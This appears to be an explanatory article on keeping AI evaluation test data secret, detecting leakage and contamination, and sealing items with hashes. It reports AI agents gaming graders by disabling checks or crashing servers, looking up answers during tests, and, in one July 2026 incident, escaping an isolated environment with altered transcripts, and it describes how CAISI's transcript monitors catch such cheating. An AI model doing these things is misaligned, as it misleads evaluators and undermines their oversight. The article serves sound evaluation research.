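# How evaluators handle compromised held-out data and decide whether to stop a confirmatory analysis

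## What a held-out batch is and why evaluators commit to it in advance

A held-out batch is a set of test items that an evaluator keeps from both the system under test and the analysts until one planned use. Each item is a single question or task with a way of scoring the answer. In AI research, the system under test is usually a large language model, the kind of model behind current chatbots. The evaluator wants to know how well it handles a type of question in general, such as school arithmetic or finding errors in a medical calculation. A score on questions the model has already seen is poor evidence of that, because it may have memorized the answers.

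Besides keeping the held-out data secret, a careful evaluator writes down, before any results exist, which claim the test should settle, on which data and by what rule, in a form that outsiders can check later. This is called a commitment. It may be a promise not to train on the items, or a published fingerprint of the file that holds them. With both secrecy and a commitment, an evaluator can claim more from a good score than a looser test would allow. If either fails, the evaluator has to decide which data to set aside, whether to continue the planned analysis, and what the results can still support.

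### Secret items, one use

Developers train language models on text from much of the public web, so a publicly posted test may end up in a later model's training data. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a direct check for this using GSM8k, a public set of grade-school mathematics problems. Other researchers wrote a new set, GSM1k, to mirror it, and accuracy fell by up to 13 percent on the new problems for models in the Phi and Mistral families. The comparison assumes that the two sets are equally hard, which is why the researchers modeled GSM1k on GSM8k.

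A held-out batch can become less reliable as a test even if nobody reads its items, because a little information about the batch passes into the system each time a developer changes it in response to a score. Suppose a team tries twenty worthless changes, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing the test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Many competition organisers can see this effect because they score entries repeatedly on one hidden set and then score the best entries on an unused set. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), the comparison frequently reveals significant overfitting, meaning that the entries have adapted to the quirks of the reused set.

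Held-out data can be reused to a limited extent if access to it is controlled. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a method in which analysts never query the held-out data directly. They work on a training set, and a program compares each finding there with the held-out set. If the two differ a lot, the program releases a figure with random noise added, so that each answer reveals little about the held-out data. The method can handle only a limited number of bad hypotheses, which *The Generic Holdout* (2018) puts at roughly the square of the size of the held-out set. The one-use rule is therefore stricter than the mathematics requires, but an evaluator who simply looks at the score a second time has none of this protection.

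### Confirmatory and exploratory analysis

A confirmatory analysis is a test whose hypothesis, data and decision rule the analysts fixed before they saw the results. An exploratory analysis is one they chose or changed afterwards. It can suggest a claim but can't test it, because the data that prompted the claim will tend to agree with it. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018) write in *The preregistration revolution* that science needs both exploration, to generate hypotheses from existing observations, and confirmation, to test them on new ones, and that the problem is mistaking one for the other.

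With language models the mistake is easy to make, since another run takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated the range of results an analyst could get when testing whether models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards an arbitrary number. Across 2,430 defensible combinations of model, prompt, question and outlier rule, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so an analyst could have published either result, by intent or by bad luck.

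A smaller case shows how easily exploration can make a hypothesis look stronger than it is. In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, Modgil (2026) trained small neural networks on simulated fluid flow and predicted that an extra training term would lower a certain correlation by at least 0.20 in two types of network. The prediction failed because, in one type, freshly trained networks showed a drop of only 0.149 on the sealed data. The networks from the exploratory phase would have passed on the same data, with a drop of 0.262. Modgil therefore needed new networks as well as new data to detect the failure.

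The usual way to keep the two kinds of analysis apart is preregistration, a dated public or sealed record of the hypotheses, data and analysis, made before anyone sees the results. In Vaccaro's template for AI experiments, researchers record the exact model version, the prompts word for word, the generation settings, the primary outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule. They also record how many prompts they tried before settling on one and how they will treat refused or malformed answers, because dropping those answers or counting them as wrong can change the result.

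Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, objects that people use "preregistration" to mean two different things. Registering a theory's prediction exposes the theory to refutation, while registering an analysis plan limits false positives. The plan matters more for a held-out test, because an evaluator with no theory of why a model should do well can still run a sound confirmatory analysis.

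Researchers can also hold out the model instead of the items. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), the researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, registered a protocol, and waited for new releases. The first eligible one, Grok 4.20, supplied the confirmatory result, and five later models served as exploratory follow-ups. Nobody could have searched for a favourable result on models that did not exist yet. The design does not protect against a developer training on the items if they are public.

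As of October 2025, AI publication venues did not require preregistration, according to *Reproducibility* (2025). *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, includes an item on whether a publicly verifiable design plan preceded the evaluation.

### An intact evaluation, in order

Cruz and Aji's proposal is a convenient model because it sets out the whole sequence. They want an occasional exam for language models, run like the International Mathematical Olympiad. The rules would be public well in advance, but even the types of task would stay secret until scoring. It is a position paper and nobody has run a pilot, so it offers no evidence that the design works.

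The seal in such a design depends on a hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single character of the file changes the string. An evaluator can publish the string while keeping the file secret. After the evaluator releases the file, anyone can recompute the string and compare it with the published one.

1. Write the items. The organisers issue a public call for difficult tasks, lasting four to six weeks. Task authors do not enter models in the same round, or do so only behind strict firewalls. The organisers screen the tasks for duplicates and near-duplicates of existing text.
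2. Seal them. A small committee holds the items and scoring code, and the organisers publish a hash of the encrypted archive. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, has a working version of this step: its makers published a SHA-256 commitment to 1,200 test items. They generate the items from a secret key, so that a new key yields a replacement batch if items leak.
3. Freeze the model and the analysis. Entrants hand over the model itself, or commit to a fixed version of a service that they run. The organisers fix how they will treat retries, timeouts and the averaging of scores. Cruz and Aji cite a finding that companies tested up to 27 private variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before making one public. Under the freeze each entrant submits one.
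4. Run once. One harness, the program that feeds items to the model and records its answers, handles every entry within one or two weeks. If the organisers find a scoring bug, they disclose it, patch the harness and rerun every entry.
5. Open the seal. The evaluators check the files against their hashes and bring the model's outputs together with the answers.
6. Report. Scores come out first, task by task. The items, scoring code and harness follow within two to four weeks, along with any exclusions and the reasons for them, so that outsiders can repeat the check.

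A research team can follow the same order on its own. *Before the Choice* (2026) studied what happens inside a language model before it makes a choice. The researchers froze their protocol and ran the model on 4,800 locked test cases. They stored the model's internal activations separately from the answer files, verified the hashes, and then ran the whole analysis in a single 30-second computation, without retraining or changing thresholds.

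The written plan needs as much protection as the held-out items. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) explains that evaluators write most of their criteria in ordinary language, which is easy to reword after an inconvenient result. The researchers therefore put a hash in the specification file and tagged that version in their git history before any production data existed.

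The Olympiad design has two weaknesses even if everyone follows the rules. First, the organisers seal the tasks before the call for submissions, which stays open for another four to six weeks, so a leak during that time would reach entrants who can still change their models. Second, to test closed models, the organisers have to send the items to a service that the developer controls. Cruz and Aji concede that a version commitment can't reveal hidden routing or undisclosed tools in that service, and they would report results from closed models as a separate, lower tier of assurance.

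### Spent batches: the HydroJEV rounds

A team that is still improving a system will need more than one confirmatory test, and so more than one batch. Mu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a series of batches in *HydroJEV* to test whether a fast model called Jev could tell if an alarm in a water network came from a cyberattack, a physical fault, normal operation or a faulty sensor. Each item was a six-hour window of simulated sensor readings. Before generating the windows for each round, the team froze the question, the analysis code and the hypotheses, and hashed the question, the source code and the analysis script. After the round, its windows became development data, which the team could inspect and use for tuning but could not reuse as a sealed test.

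| Round | Sealed windows scored | Design under test | What the designers had already seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | Jev alone | training and development windows |
| 2 | 400 | the same design again | the above and round 1 |
| 3 | 399 | Jev with extra physics checks | the above and round 2 |
| 4 | 400 | Jev as a first filter before a second judge | filters designed on round 2 and checked on round 3 |

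Round 4 showed why fresh windows were worth the effort. One filter accepted every harmless verdict from Jev and sent the rest to a hand-written rule tree. On the windows from rounds 2 and 3, it beat the rule tree by 0.047 and Jev alone by 0.049 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1 and weights the four causes equally. On fresh windows, it scored 0.001 below the rule tree and 0.035 below Jev alone. A more cautious filter, which accepted a harmless verdict only when the rule tree gave the same one and sent everything else to a slower language model, stayed within its preregistered margin. If the team had used only the earlier windows, the evidence for both filters would have looked respectable.

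Mu and colleagues disclose two flaws in how they held data out. The program that generated windows added 100,000 to the random seed whenever an attempt failed. Development seeds started at 1,300,000 and one set of round-1 seeds at 1,500,000, so the two sets could share seeds. Three of the 40 windows in that round-1 set were identical to development windows. The team kept the results, noted a slight optimistic bias, and spaced the seeds properly afterwards. Seven other language models also answered the round-2 windows after the team had seen Jev's results on them. This is a looser standard than using a batch only once, but the team discloses the reuse in the paper's list of rounds.

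This team could easily produce fresh windows with a simulator. The one-use rule is much harder to follow for people who write items by hand, but other researchers still follow it. *Aegix Pulse* (2026) rules out tuning a later version on a revealed dataset and then presenting that dataset as independent confirmation. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports a series of "lockbox" tests, each hashed before any model output and run once. In the first test, a hypothesis failed on one question set and held on another, and the researchers reported both results. Modgil declined to rerun a single network on a used set, even to settle a doubt about a result that had passed, and used exploration data for the check.

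### When something looks wrong

If a question resembling a sealed item appears on a web forum, the evaluator has a suspicion. It becomes a compromise once someone establishes leakage, meaning that information about the items or answers reached the system, its developers or the analysts before or during the test. An established commitment failure, such as a hash that does not match, is also a compromise. While the facts are unclear, the evaluator can quarantine the affected items, which means preserving them unused until their status is decided. The evaluator can also halt the confirmatory analysis, which stops it temporarily. Voiding the analysis ends it permanently, and no confirmatory claim may rest on it. A false alarm can justify a quarantine and a halt, since neither commits the evaluator to voiding the analysis.

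In a hypothetical example, an evaluator writes 400 items, shuffles them, divides them into eight batches of 50 and publishes a separate hash for each batch. The evaluator preregisters the claim that a model's accuracy exceeds 70 percent. The estimand, the exact quantity to be estimated, is the share of items of this kind that the model answers correctly on a single attempt. Refusals and blanks count as wrong.

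The evaluator uses all 400 items in a single one-sided test at the 5 percent level. The evaluator accepts the claim if a model with a true accuracy of 70 percent would score at least as high as the observed result no more than 5 percent of the time. If the items are treated as independent, an exact binomial calculation gives a minimum passing score of 296 correct answers, or 74 percent. A model with a true accuracy of 70 percent would reach that score about 4.4 percent of the time. The evaluator registers this plan, freezes the model version and the scoring program, and schedules a single run on all eight batches.

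## What counts as leakage and how it is detected

Held-out data can leak to the system under test, its developers or the analysts, so an evaluator who suspects a leak needs to find out what leaked, where it went and when. Both the damage and the available evidence depend on these details.

The leaked information may concern a question, an answer or the grader (the program or person that scores the answers). A model that has memorized the answers can score well without solving the problems. A developer who has read only the questions can write practice material aimed at them, which will raise the score even though no test item entered the training data. If an analyst who has seen early results chooses a favourable rule for counting refusals, the analysis is no longer confirmatory, even though the model's answers may be sound.

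The timing of a leak matters because a model can absorb an item in training, benefit when developers tune it against test scores, or find the answer during the test. In the hypothetical evaluation with 400 items, the evaluator freezes the model version before the run. If an item first appears on a web forum after the freeze, the model can't have learned it from that post in training, but it could still find the post if it can search the web while it answers.

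### Five types of leak

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort leaks by the safeguard that fails to stop them. Their scheme covers only leaks to the model, not leaks to analysts.

| Type | What reaches the model | Example | Safeguard it gets past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item, in any form | A web crawl picks up a public test with its answers | Filters that look for matching text, if someone has reworded the item |
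| Derivative | The document behind the item | An evaluator writes private genetics questions from published case reports, and the reports are in the training data | Keeping the items secret |
| Temporal | The later outcome | An item asks which gene causes a disease, given only early evidence, and the model's training data include the discovery | Checking the item's sources, which all predate the discovery |
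| Distributional | The pattern | A model solves new word problems built on a familiar template, then fails when the names or numbers change | Writing the items after the model's training cutoff |
| Acquired | The answer, during the run | An agent finds the solution on a web page or in a leftover file | Every safeguard on training data |

A private test set prevents direct leakage and also stops an agent from looking up the answers online, so Angulo and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they argue that it prevents only direct leakage. It doesn't prevent leakage through the case reports or from answers the evaluator leaves in the agent's working folder.

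Distributional leakage fits the definition least well because no information about any particular held-out item has reached the model. It is instead a reason to doubt that the score measures what the evaluator claims. It also has a different remedy, in which the evaluator decides in advance on harmless changes to the items, such as new names or numbers, and reports the scores with and without them.

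Outsiders have trouble applying these categories. Two coders from outside the team read 29 evaluation documents and agreed only 55 percent of the time on how to code acquired leakage. Many of their disagreements were about whether the category applied at all. Evaluators also report little about leakage. Of the 38 documents Angulo and colleagues examined, 5 percent fully described controls on direct leakage, and none addressed all five types of leakage.

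### Paraphrases, public sources and search results

A reworded item still counts as leakage. Angulo and colleagues propose asking whether holding the item back would have prevented the exposure, and for a paraphrase or a translation it would have. They cite an experiment in which reworded test items got past text-matching filters and raised a 13-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-4, a much stronger model.

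A public document that contains the answer is harder to classify, since the evaluator never controlled it. Whether it counts as leakage depends on what the evaluator claims the test measures. Suppose a model has read the published case report behind a diagnosis question. Having read it is part of the ability under test if the claim is that the model knows the medical literature, but it inflates the score if the claim is that the model can work out a diagnosis from the evidence, because the model can skip the reasoning. The evaluator should therefore state the claim in the preregistration, since after a surprising score they could pick whichever claim suits the result.

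A benchmark's name in a search result suggests leakage but doesn't prove it. The link may lead to the full answer key, to a paper that mentions the benchmark in passing, or to a page the model never opens. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy on questions with such links was higher on four medical benchmarks and lower on two.

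Similarly, only some cheating on the grader counts as leakage. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, uses the term "grader gaming" when a model disables a check in the code so that its faulty program passes. This isn't leakage, because the model has received no information about the answer. It is leakage if the model has received information about a hidden grading rule that its instructions leave out.

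### Access logs and canary strings

An access log is the most direct evidence of a leak to people. The evaluator keeps the items in one store, records every account that opens them, and compares the record with the list of people and programs that had a reason to open them. An unexplained entry shows that an account read the items at a certain time, but not what the reader did with them. A log also misses anything that happens outside the store, such as someone photographing a screen. If the evaluator has to send items to a developer's own service, the developer holds the most important log.

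A canary string is a long random string that an evaluator puts in every copy of the test files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. An evaluator can also give a model the first part of the string and check whether it produces the rest. A correct completion is practically never luck, because if 16 random hexadecimal digits remain, a guess has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of being right.

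If a model can complete a benchmark's canary string, that shows only that it trained on some document containing the string, which might be a web page about canaries. A failed completion is even weaker evidence that the questions didn't leak, because someone who reposts them can leave the string out, and the model may have read the string without memorizing it. A canary helps against accidental crawling, but it can't stop a developer who ignores it.

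### Asking the model to recite the test

If a model can write out a test item word for word, it has probably seen it. Evaluators usually check for this by giving the model the first part of an item as plain text, letting it continue with the words to which it assigns the highest probability, and comparing the result with the real ending. However, a model can match an easily guessed ending without having seen the item.

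In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) measured how often guessable endings cause false alarms in seven models with public weights. The controls were 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. All seven models predate the 2026 problems, so a match on those can't come from training.

When the prompt contained 60 percent of each problem, exact matching produced no false alarms. At 80 percent, it flagged 8.6 percent of the model–problem pairs and 6.2 percent on the 2026 problems alone. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left to complete after an 80 percent prompt. A looser rule that accepts close overlap flagged up to 6.7 percent of the controls for a single model, even with the 60 percent prompt. The rates for individual models are rough because there were only 60 controls.

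Anand found that comparing a model with models from other families removes many of these errors. If unrelated models complete the same item, the ending is probably predictable. On MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems, the comparison cut the share of flagged items from 8.0 to 1.6 percent for Olmo-3-7B. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share fell only from 22.6 to 11.4 percent, as that model seems to have memorized material that the others had not.

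The test can also miss leaks. Earlier researchers had found that another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems exactly when given the first 60 percent of each. DeepSeek later trained a reasoning model on top of it, and that model completed 2.6 percent. Anand calls this consistent with a missed leak, though not proof of one. The later training may have removed the model's ability to recite the problems but not the advantage of having seen them.

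### The Benchleaking experiment

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, avoided the guessable endings by looking for test items that appear nowhere in the prompt. They used base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions and tend to continue in whatever format they are given. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, disabled the signals that normally end the output, and let it keep writing. Then they searched the output for other items from the same test.

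Under the matching rule, an item counted as leaked only if the model wrote the complete question, every option or supporting passage, and the reference answer together. Capitalization and spacing could differ, but paraphrases and different programs that solved the same problem did not count.

The team tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks. These are the shares of test items that leaked on five of them:

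| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| WinoGrande (pronoun-style puzzles) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

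The ERNIE results are hard to explain unless the model was trained on the test files. After answering one HumanEval problem, the model wrote out the next four in their published order, with the reference solutions. It reproduced a typo, "examble", from the original. In one OpenBookQA output, 14 of the next 15 items matched completely.

The WinoGrande figures probably don't reflect real leaks. The benchmark consists of twin sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, a surgeon's colleague gets either the "easier" or the "harder" cases. A model that sees one twin in the prompt can swap the word to produce the other, which then appears leaked even if the model has never read it. All four models have rates between 12.6 and 14.4 percent, including the two with almost no matches elsewhere, which supports this explanation.

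A rate of zero doesn't show that a model is free of leakage either. HumanEval+ uses the same programming problems as HumanEval but has its own reference solutions, and ERNIE's rate there was 6.1 percent. A model can evidently have memorized nearly all of the problems and still pass a strict check if the check uses a different version of the answers.

To estimate how much the leaks might have raised scores, Qin and colleagues rescored each model with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The new score is more a penalty than an estimate of ability, since a model may well be able to solve a problem it has also memorized.

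They also looked for leaked grading rules in Terminal-Bench 4.0, where an agent carries out tasks on a computer and hidden tests check the result. An automatic judge found possible hidden rules in Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output during normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. One task asked for a four-part harmony without specifying vocal ranges. When the team asked the model to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges from the hidden test. Vocal ranges are also textbook knowledge, so this is weaker evidence of leakage than a copied typo.

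### Statistical traces of training

Exposure to a test file may affect a model too weakly for it to recite the text. In 2023, Oren and colleagues devised an early test for such exposure, based on the order of the items. If the order of a test file is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should assign the published order no higher probability than any other. The evaluator calculates the probability that the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, then does the same for, say, 99 random shuffles. Without exposure, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable.

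The order test needs the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It also misses a leak if the developer shuffled the items before training, or if the items came from separate web pages rather than one file.

Newer methods pool weak signals from many items. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three of them on 25 models:

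- LLM Dataset Inference measures how familiar each text appears to be to the model, and checks whether the suspect set looks more familiar than a reference set that the model has definitely not seen.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does much the same, but it generates an artificial reference set for cases where no real one exists.
- CoDeC shows the model one item from the set before another. If this makes the model less confident about the second item, the method counts it as a sign of memorization.

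Only 201 of 335 results (60 percent) were correct, though this figure depends on the mix of cases. The methods failed in different ways. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases in a favourable setting, the Pythia models, whose training data are public. But it raised false alarms when the suspect and reference sets differed in content. Normal-sized benchmarks had too little text for Post-Hoc Dataset Inference. CoDeC gave similar scores to the parts of a dataset that the model had and hadn't trained on.

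*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) distinguishes invalid audits from underpowered ones. An audit is invalid if the reference set doesn't match the suspect set, because any difference in results may reflect the sets' content rather than a leak. It is underpowered if it includes too few items to reveal a leak of the size that matters. An unused replacement batch from the same pool of items is an excellent reference set, so validity is less of a worry for an evaluator who has one, but power remains a serious concern. Zarzecki and colleagues used at least 1,000 texts for the final step of LLM Dataset Inference, while a batch in the hypothetical evaluation has 50.

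### After reinforcement learning

Developers often finish training a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. This can hide an earlier leak. Wang, Li and colleagues showed this in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They randomly chose half the questions in each of six benchmarks and trained the models on them, using answers from a stronger model. They then tested whether ten detectors could distinguish the leaked half from the other half, before and after a short period of reinforcement learning.

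Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random leaked question above a random unleaked one, so 50 percent is chance. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the best detector's score fell from 89 to 80 percent after reinforcement learning on clean questions. A simpler detector, which uses the probability the model assigns to its own answers, fell from 75 to 61 percent. The model's average score on the questions still stayed about 7 points above that of a model trained without the leaked questions.

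Wang, Li and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a rule that limits how far a single update can move the model. Without clipping, the simpler detector lost about 2 points instead of 14. Since many reinforcement learning methods use clipping, a developer could unintentionally hide a leak by using one.

In another experiment, the researchers trained strong reasoning models on leaked questions with worked solutions as the final training step. Almost every detector then performed close to chance. The models had become more confident on similar questions they had never seen, so the leaked and unleaked halves looked alike. This is a problem for an evaluator who relies on a replacement batch from the same pool, because the more closely that batch matches the suspect one, the more of the extra confidence may carry over to it.

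Items can also leak during reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most detectors look for text that earlier training stages have made more probable, while reinforcement learning works through rewards. No benchmark for such leaks existed, so the paper introduces RL-MIA to simulate them. Wang, Li and colleagues found that adding test questions only during reinforcement learning did not significantly change scores, but their training runs were short.

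*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of these methods, points out that they can reveal past contamination but can't certify that a test will stay clean. The evaluator would have to repeat the check for each new model version.

### Comparison with freshly written items

An evaluator can test for leakage by comparing a model's scores on the suspect items with its scores on newly written equivalents, as the GSM1k study did for school mathematics. This doesn't require examining the model's internals. A much higher score on the old items suggests that the model was trained on them, provided the new ones are no harder.

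Qin and colleagues compare models' scores on 89 programming tasks with their scores on modified versions of the same tasks. Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8 to 62.5 percent. These drops could come from leaked tasks, heavy practice on similar ones, or modifications that made the tasks harder. Drawing both sets at random from one pool solves the difficulty problem, but the evaluator has to do it before the leak.

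Small leaks are also hard to detect with small samples. Suppose a model scores about 75 percent and the evaluator compares its scores on 200 old items and 200 new ones. The 95 percent margin of error on the difference is about 8.5 points, so the comparison will usually miss a leak that raises the score by 5 points.

### Leaks during the run

Agents that search the web can find a test question together with its answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied this on six public medical benchmarks, mostly with Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent whose searches and visited pages they could read in full. They looked for three levels of exposure:

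1. Benchmark metadata. A program checks the addresses in the search results for benchmark names and for sites that host datasets or exam questions.
2. Question context. The program finds the longest stretch of text that a visited page shares with the question, and divides its length by the length of the question.
3. Explicit answer. Another language model reads the retrieved text and judges whether it gives the answer away.

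The check for explicit answers worked fairly well. On the Medbullets benchmark, it found 83.3 percent of the cases that human reviewers had identified and raised no false alarms. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, 94.85 percent of its detections were correct, but the team didn't measure how many MedQA cases the check missed.

On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, the agent found the answers to about a quarter of the questions online. For those questions, its provisional answer was right 19 percent of the time just before it found the answer and 79 percent of the time one turn later. Finding a question without its answer helped much less reliably.

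The effect on whole benchmarks is less clear. The researchers estimate the inflation at up to 4 percent on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This figure appears to be the difference between overall accuracy (24.8 percent) and accuracy on questions where no benchmark link came up (20.8 percent), which assumes that both groups of questions were equally hard. The agent retrieved an explicit answer on only three of the 149 questions, which could account for at most 2 points of the gap. The rest may come from differences in difficulty, chance, or leaks that the detector missed.

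Leakage can be widespread and still inflate a score only slightly. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, visited pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but its accuracy was 99 percent with web search and 97 percent without. The model could already answer nearly all of the questions without searching, so leaked answers could raise its accuracy very little. A score from such a run is still almost no evidence of how the agent would do on questions that aren't online.

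### How CAISI reviews transcripts

A transcript is the full log of a run, including the agent's messages, the commands it issued and the results. It is the best place to find leaks at test time, but long runs produce far more text than people can read. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, therefore built a tool to search its old logs, as Hamin and Edelman describe in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) sets out the procedure:

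1. Staff write a rubric of known cheating methods for each benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to leave alone.
2. Three language models review each transcript against the rubric. They also receive the score and the intended solution.
3. Each reviewer names the type of cheating, points to the relevant messages and gives a confidence from 1 to 10.
4. The tool averages the confidence scores and reports a detection if the average is at least 5.

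Human reviewers then confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, it helped to start with reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search, and narrow the rules afterwards. Giving the reviewers the intended solution reduced false alarms because they could see when an unusual approach was legitimate.

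Successful cheating was mostly rare. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, agents succeeded by looking up the solution online in 0.3 percent of logged attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, they looked up a later version of the code in 0.1 percent. Grader gaming was more common on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, at 4.8 percent, mainly because agents could crash a server without using the security flaw under test. Hamin and Edelman call these figures lower bounds because the tool may have missed cases.

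Some cases are borderline. CAISI found that Claude Opus 4 had searched a project's version history and opened a later change to the tests for the bug it was fixing. CAISI did not count this as a leaked solution because the model never viewed the fix. But the change revealed something about how later tests would check the problem, which a strict evaluator could call a leak of information about the grader.

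CAISI now runs coding evaluations offline and limits internet access in cyber evaluations to package installation and approved websites. It has also contributed its methods to a joint paper with the UK AI Security Institute, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

Transcript review works only if the transcript is complete and genuine. Commercial research agents often return just a summary and a list of links. In July 2026, models taking a cyber evaluation broke out of their isolated environment and into another company's systems, and Angulo and colleagues note that investigators found altered transcripts. If an agent can get out of its environment, the evaluator needs a separate record of network traffic that the agent can't reach.

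### When one batch scores too well

Suppose that in the hypothetical evaluation one batch comes back with 48 of 50 correct, while the other seven have 254 of 350 between them. That is 96 percent against 72.6 percent. If nothing leaked, both figures estimate the same underlying accuracy, and the best estimate of it is the pooled one, 302/400 or 75.5 percent. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two figures would vary by chance, is

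√(0.755 × 0.245 × (1/50 + 1/350)) ≈ 0.065

The observed difference is 0.234, so z = 0.234/0.065 ≈ 3.6. A gap at least this large in favour of the batch would arise by chance about 0.016 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.00016).

The evaluator noticed this batch because it had the highest score of eight, so the test has to allow for the number of batches compared. A 5 percent threshold for each batch would give about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the threshold by the number of batches gives 0.05/8 = 0.00625, which keeps the overall chance at 5 percent or less. The suspicious batch is far beyond that threshold. Given the other seven results, the screen would flag any score of 45 or higher.

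This still doesn't establish a leak. The p-value is the probability of such a score if only chance is at work, and something other than chance or leakage could explain the score. The scoring program may have accepted wrong answers in that batch. The developer's service may have changed between batches. Several items may be near-copies of each other, so that one insight solves them all and scores vary more than the calculation assumes. An easier set of topics is less likely here, since the evaluator shuffled the items before dividing them. Angulo and colleagues compare the general problem to two students who both score 92 percent, one by reasoning and the other by having seen the answer key.

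The screen also misses most small leaks. If the model gets every leaked item right and 72.6 percent of the others, about 32 of the 50 items would have to leak before the expected score reached 45. With only ten leaked items, the expected score would be 39, which looks ordinary. A leak that affected all eight batches equally would raise every score and leave no outlier.

The evaluator should therefore treat the 48 as a reason to look for direct evidence by rescoring the batch by hand, reading its transcripts, checking who opened its file, and testing whether the model can recite its items. A record showing that the developer's account opened the file before the freeze would be much more informative than a more precise p-value. The batch also matters for the main claim, because the total of 302 exceeds the registered minimum of 296 but would have been about 290 if this batch had matched the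 accuracy of the other seven. Deciding whether to keep the batch based on the preferred outcome would bias the result, and so would removing it because of its score.

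## How commitments fail and how a failure is established

The evaluator whose batch has suspiciously high scores can check the file against the hash published before the run. A match shows that nobody has edited or swapped the items since the hash was published, but someone could still have read them, because copying a file doesn't change its hash.

### Binding, hiding and dating

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) defines a commitment scheme as two procedures. The first turns a message and a random value into a short string, the commitment. The second takes all three and returns true or false. The scheme is binding if the committer can't later open the same commitment to a different message. It is hiding if nobody can work out the message before the committer opens the commitment.

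A good hash is binding on its own. To find two test files with the same SHA-256 hash, one to commit to and another to reveal, an evaluator would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts by brute force.

A hash doesn't hide content that is easy to guess. Suppose the evaluator publishes the hash of each answer on a four-option test. Anyone can hash the letters A, B, C and D and see which result matches, so four guesses are enough to find each answer. The remedy is a salt, a random string that the evaluator keeps secret until the opening:

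commitment = hash(salt, item)

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives every item its own 32-byte salt, so someone testing a guess would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ salts. Each item needs its own salt because the evaluator must reveal an item's salt to open it, and a shared salt would expose all the other items to guessing.

Long questions are harder to guess than letters, but a developer who finds a possible test question on a forum can still check it against a bare hash. If the wording is exactly the same, hashing the text will confirm that the question is in the held-out batch.

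Binding and hiding don't prove when a commitment was made, so the evaluator also needs a timestamp from someone else. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, used two kinds. Under a standard called RFC 3161, a commercial authority signs the hash together with the time, and anyone can later verify the signature offline. With OpenTimestamps, public servers combine hashes and record the result in the Bitcoin ledger, which nobody in the study controls. The second kind is slower. When Panossian counted, 71 of 76 proofs had reached the ledger, and the other five were from that day.

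A timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain time. To prove that a plan came before the results, the evaluator also needs evidence that the results couldn't have existed before that time.

### A tree over 400 items

With one hash for each batch of 50, a mismatch shows which batch has changed but not which item. The evaluator can narrow it down with a Merkle tree, which *PrivaDE* (2025) defines formally. For the 400 items in the hypothetical evaluation, it works as follows:

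1. The evaluator hashes each salted item together with its position number. This gives 400 hashes, the leaves of the tree.
2. The evaluator joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until one hash is left. This is the root, and the evaluator publishes it.
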